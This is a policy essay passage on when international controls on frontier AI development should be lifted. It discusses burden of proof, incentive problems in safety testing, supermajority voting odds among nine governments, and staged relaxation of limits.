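Safety tests track the danger, but when the evidence is inconclusive, their result depends on who has the burden of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. Karnofsky writes that nine months later, after a large randomized trial and other work, there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high, a situation he calls the "grey zone". A control that continued until somebody proved safety would have stayed in place throughout those months, while one that ended unless somebody proved danger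 would have lapsed on the same evidence.

Tests also create bad incentives when failure is expensive. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have required costly safeguards or a pause. A public body whose budget depended on the danger would have a reason to keep declaring it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Similar documentation could support a decision to end controls, but an examiner independent of both the developers and the controlling body would need to judge it.

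The effect of a supermajority is easier to calculate. Take nine governments, each with a 30 percent chance of misjudging whether the danger has passed, and assume that their errors are independent:

| Votes needed to end control | Chance of ending it while the danger persists | Chance of keeping it after the danger has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 9 of 9 | About 0.002% | 96% |

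Requiring a two-thirds vote to end control, rather than a simple majority, prevents most premature endings but nearly triples the chance of keeping control too long. If members instead needed six votes to renew control, the errors would reverse, with a 27 percent chance of losing it while the danger persisted. The calculation probably overstates how reliable voting is, because all nine governments would see the same quiet years and could easily make the same mistake.

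Staged release limits the damage from each mistake and provides evidence for the next decision. Altman and Brockman propose something similar for development. They would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, change those limits over time, and require developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They would judge the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which they treat as roughly equivalent to its IQ. A treaty body could reverse that process and relax its controls one threshold at a time.

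Governments can combine these rules. Anthropic's six-week delay has a review date and a condition for extension, although the company itself sets the condition and judges whether it is met. A treaty could set regular review dates, have outsiders run the tests, and require a simple majority to relax the controls by one stage but a supermajority to abolish them. Permission to publish the most dangerous models should come in the last stage, because a government can raise a limit on training and later lower it again, but it cannot recall published model weights.
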